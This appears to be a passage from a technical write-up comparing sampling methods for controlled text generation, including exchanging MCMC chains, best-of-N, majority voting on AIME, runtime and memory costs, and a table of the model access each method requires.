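The separate chains are also the closest comparison to best-of-N in these results, because the method returns the most probable of their texts. Unlike with ordinary samples, though, each chain has already revised its text many times. A majority vote among the separate chains scored 80.0% on AIME, higher than the single text from the exchanging chains but lower than the 81.7% from a vote among the exchanging chains. Voting works for questions with one correct answer but has no obvious equivalent for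 choosing a positive sentence.

Running four chains took 37.2 seconds per programming problem for the main updates, only slightly longer than the 36.1 seconds for one chain, because the GPU processed the chains together. The memory for stored intermediate results rose from 0.86 to 3.21 GB.

The same exchange could link Mix and Match chains with classifier weights of 1, 10 and 40. The chain with the lowest weight would move through neutral sentences, and the exchange would swap the positive sentences it reached into the other chains. Theodoropoulos and colleagues didn't try this, and any errors in the classifier would still affect the results.

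### What each method needs from the models

| Method | Access to the language model | What the scorer must accept |
|---|---|---|
| COLD, MuCoLa | Gradients and token vectors | The same token vectors or soft tokens, with gradients |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Control after each token | Finished text, plus a score for prefixes |
| Rewriting endings | Ability to continue a given prefix | Finished text |
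| Best-of-N | Finished text | Finished text |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all four. Many commercial services return only finished text, so users can't compute gradients and sequential Monte Carlo is impractical. Best-of-N still works there, and so does the chain that redraws the whole text, since its acceptance rule needs no probabilities from the language model. The chain is better when the user wants varied samples at a moderate weight. For a single high-scoring text, best-of-N makes better use of the same $N$ drafts because it never discards the best one.
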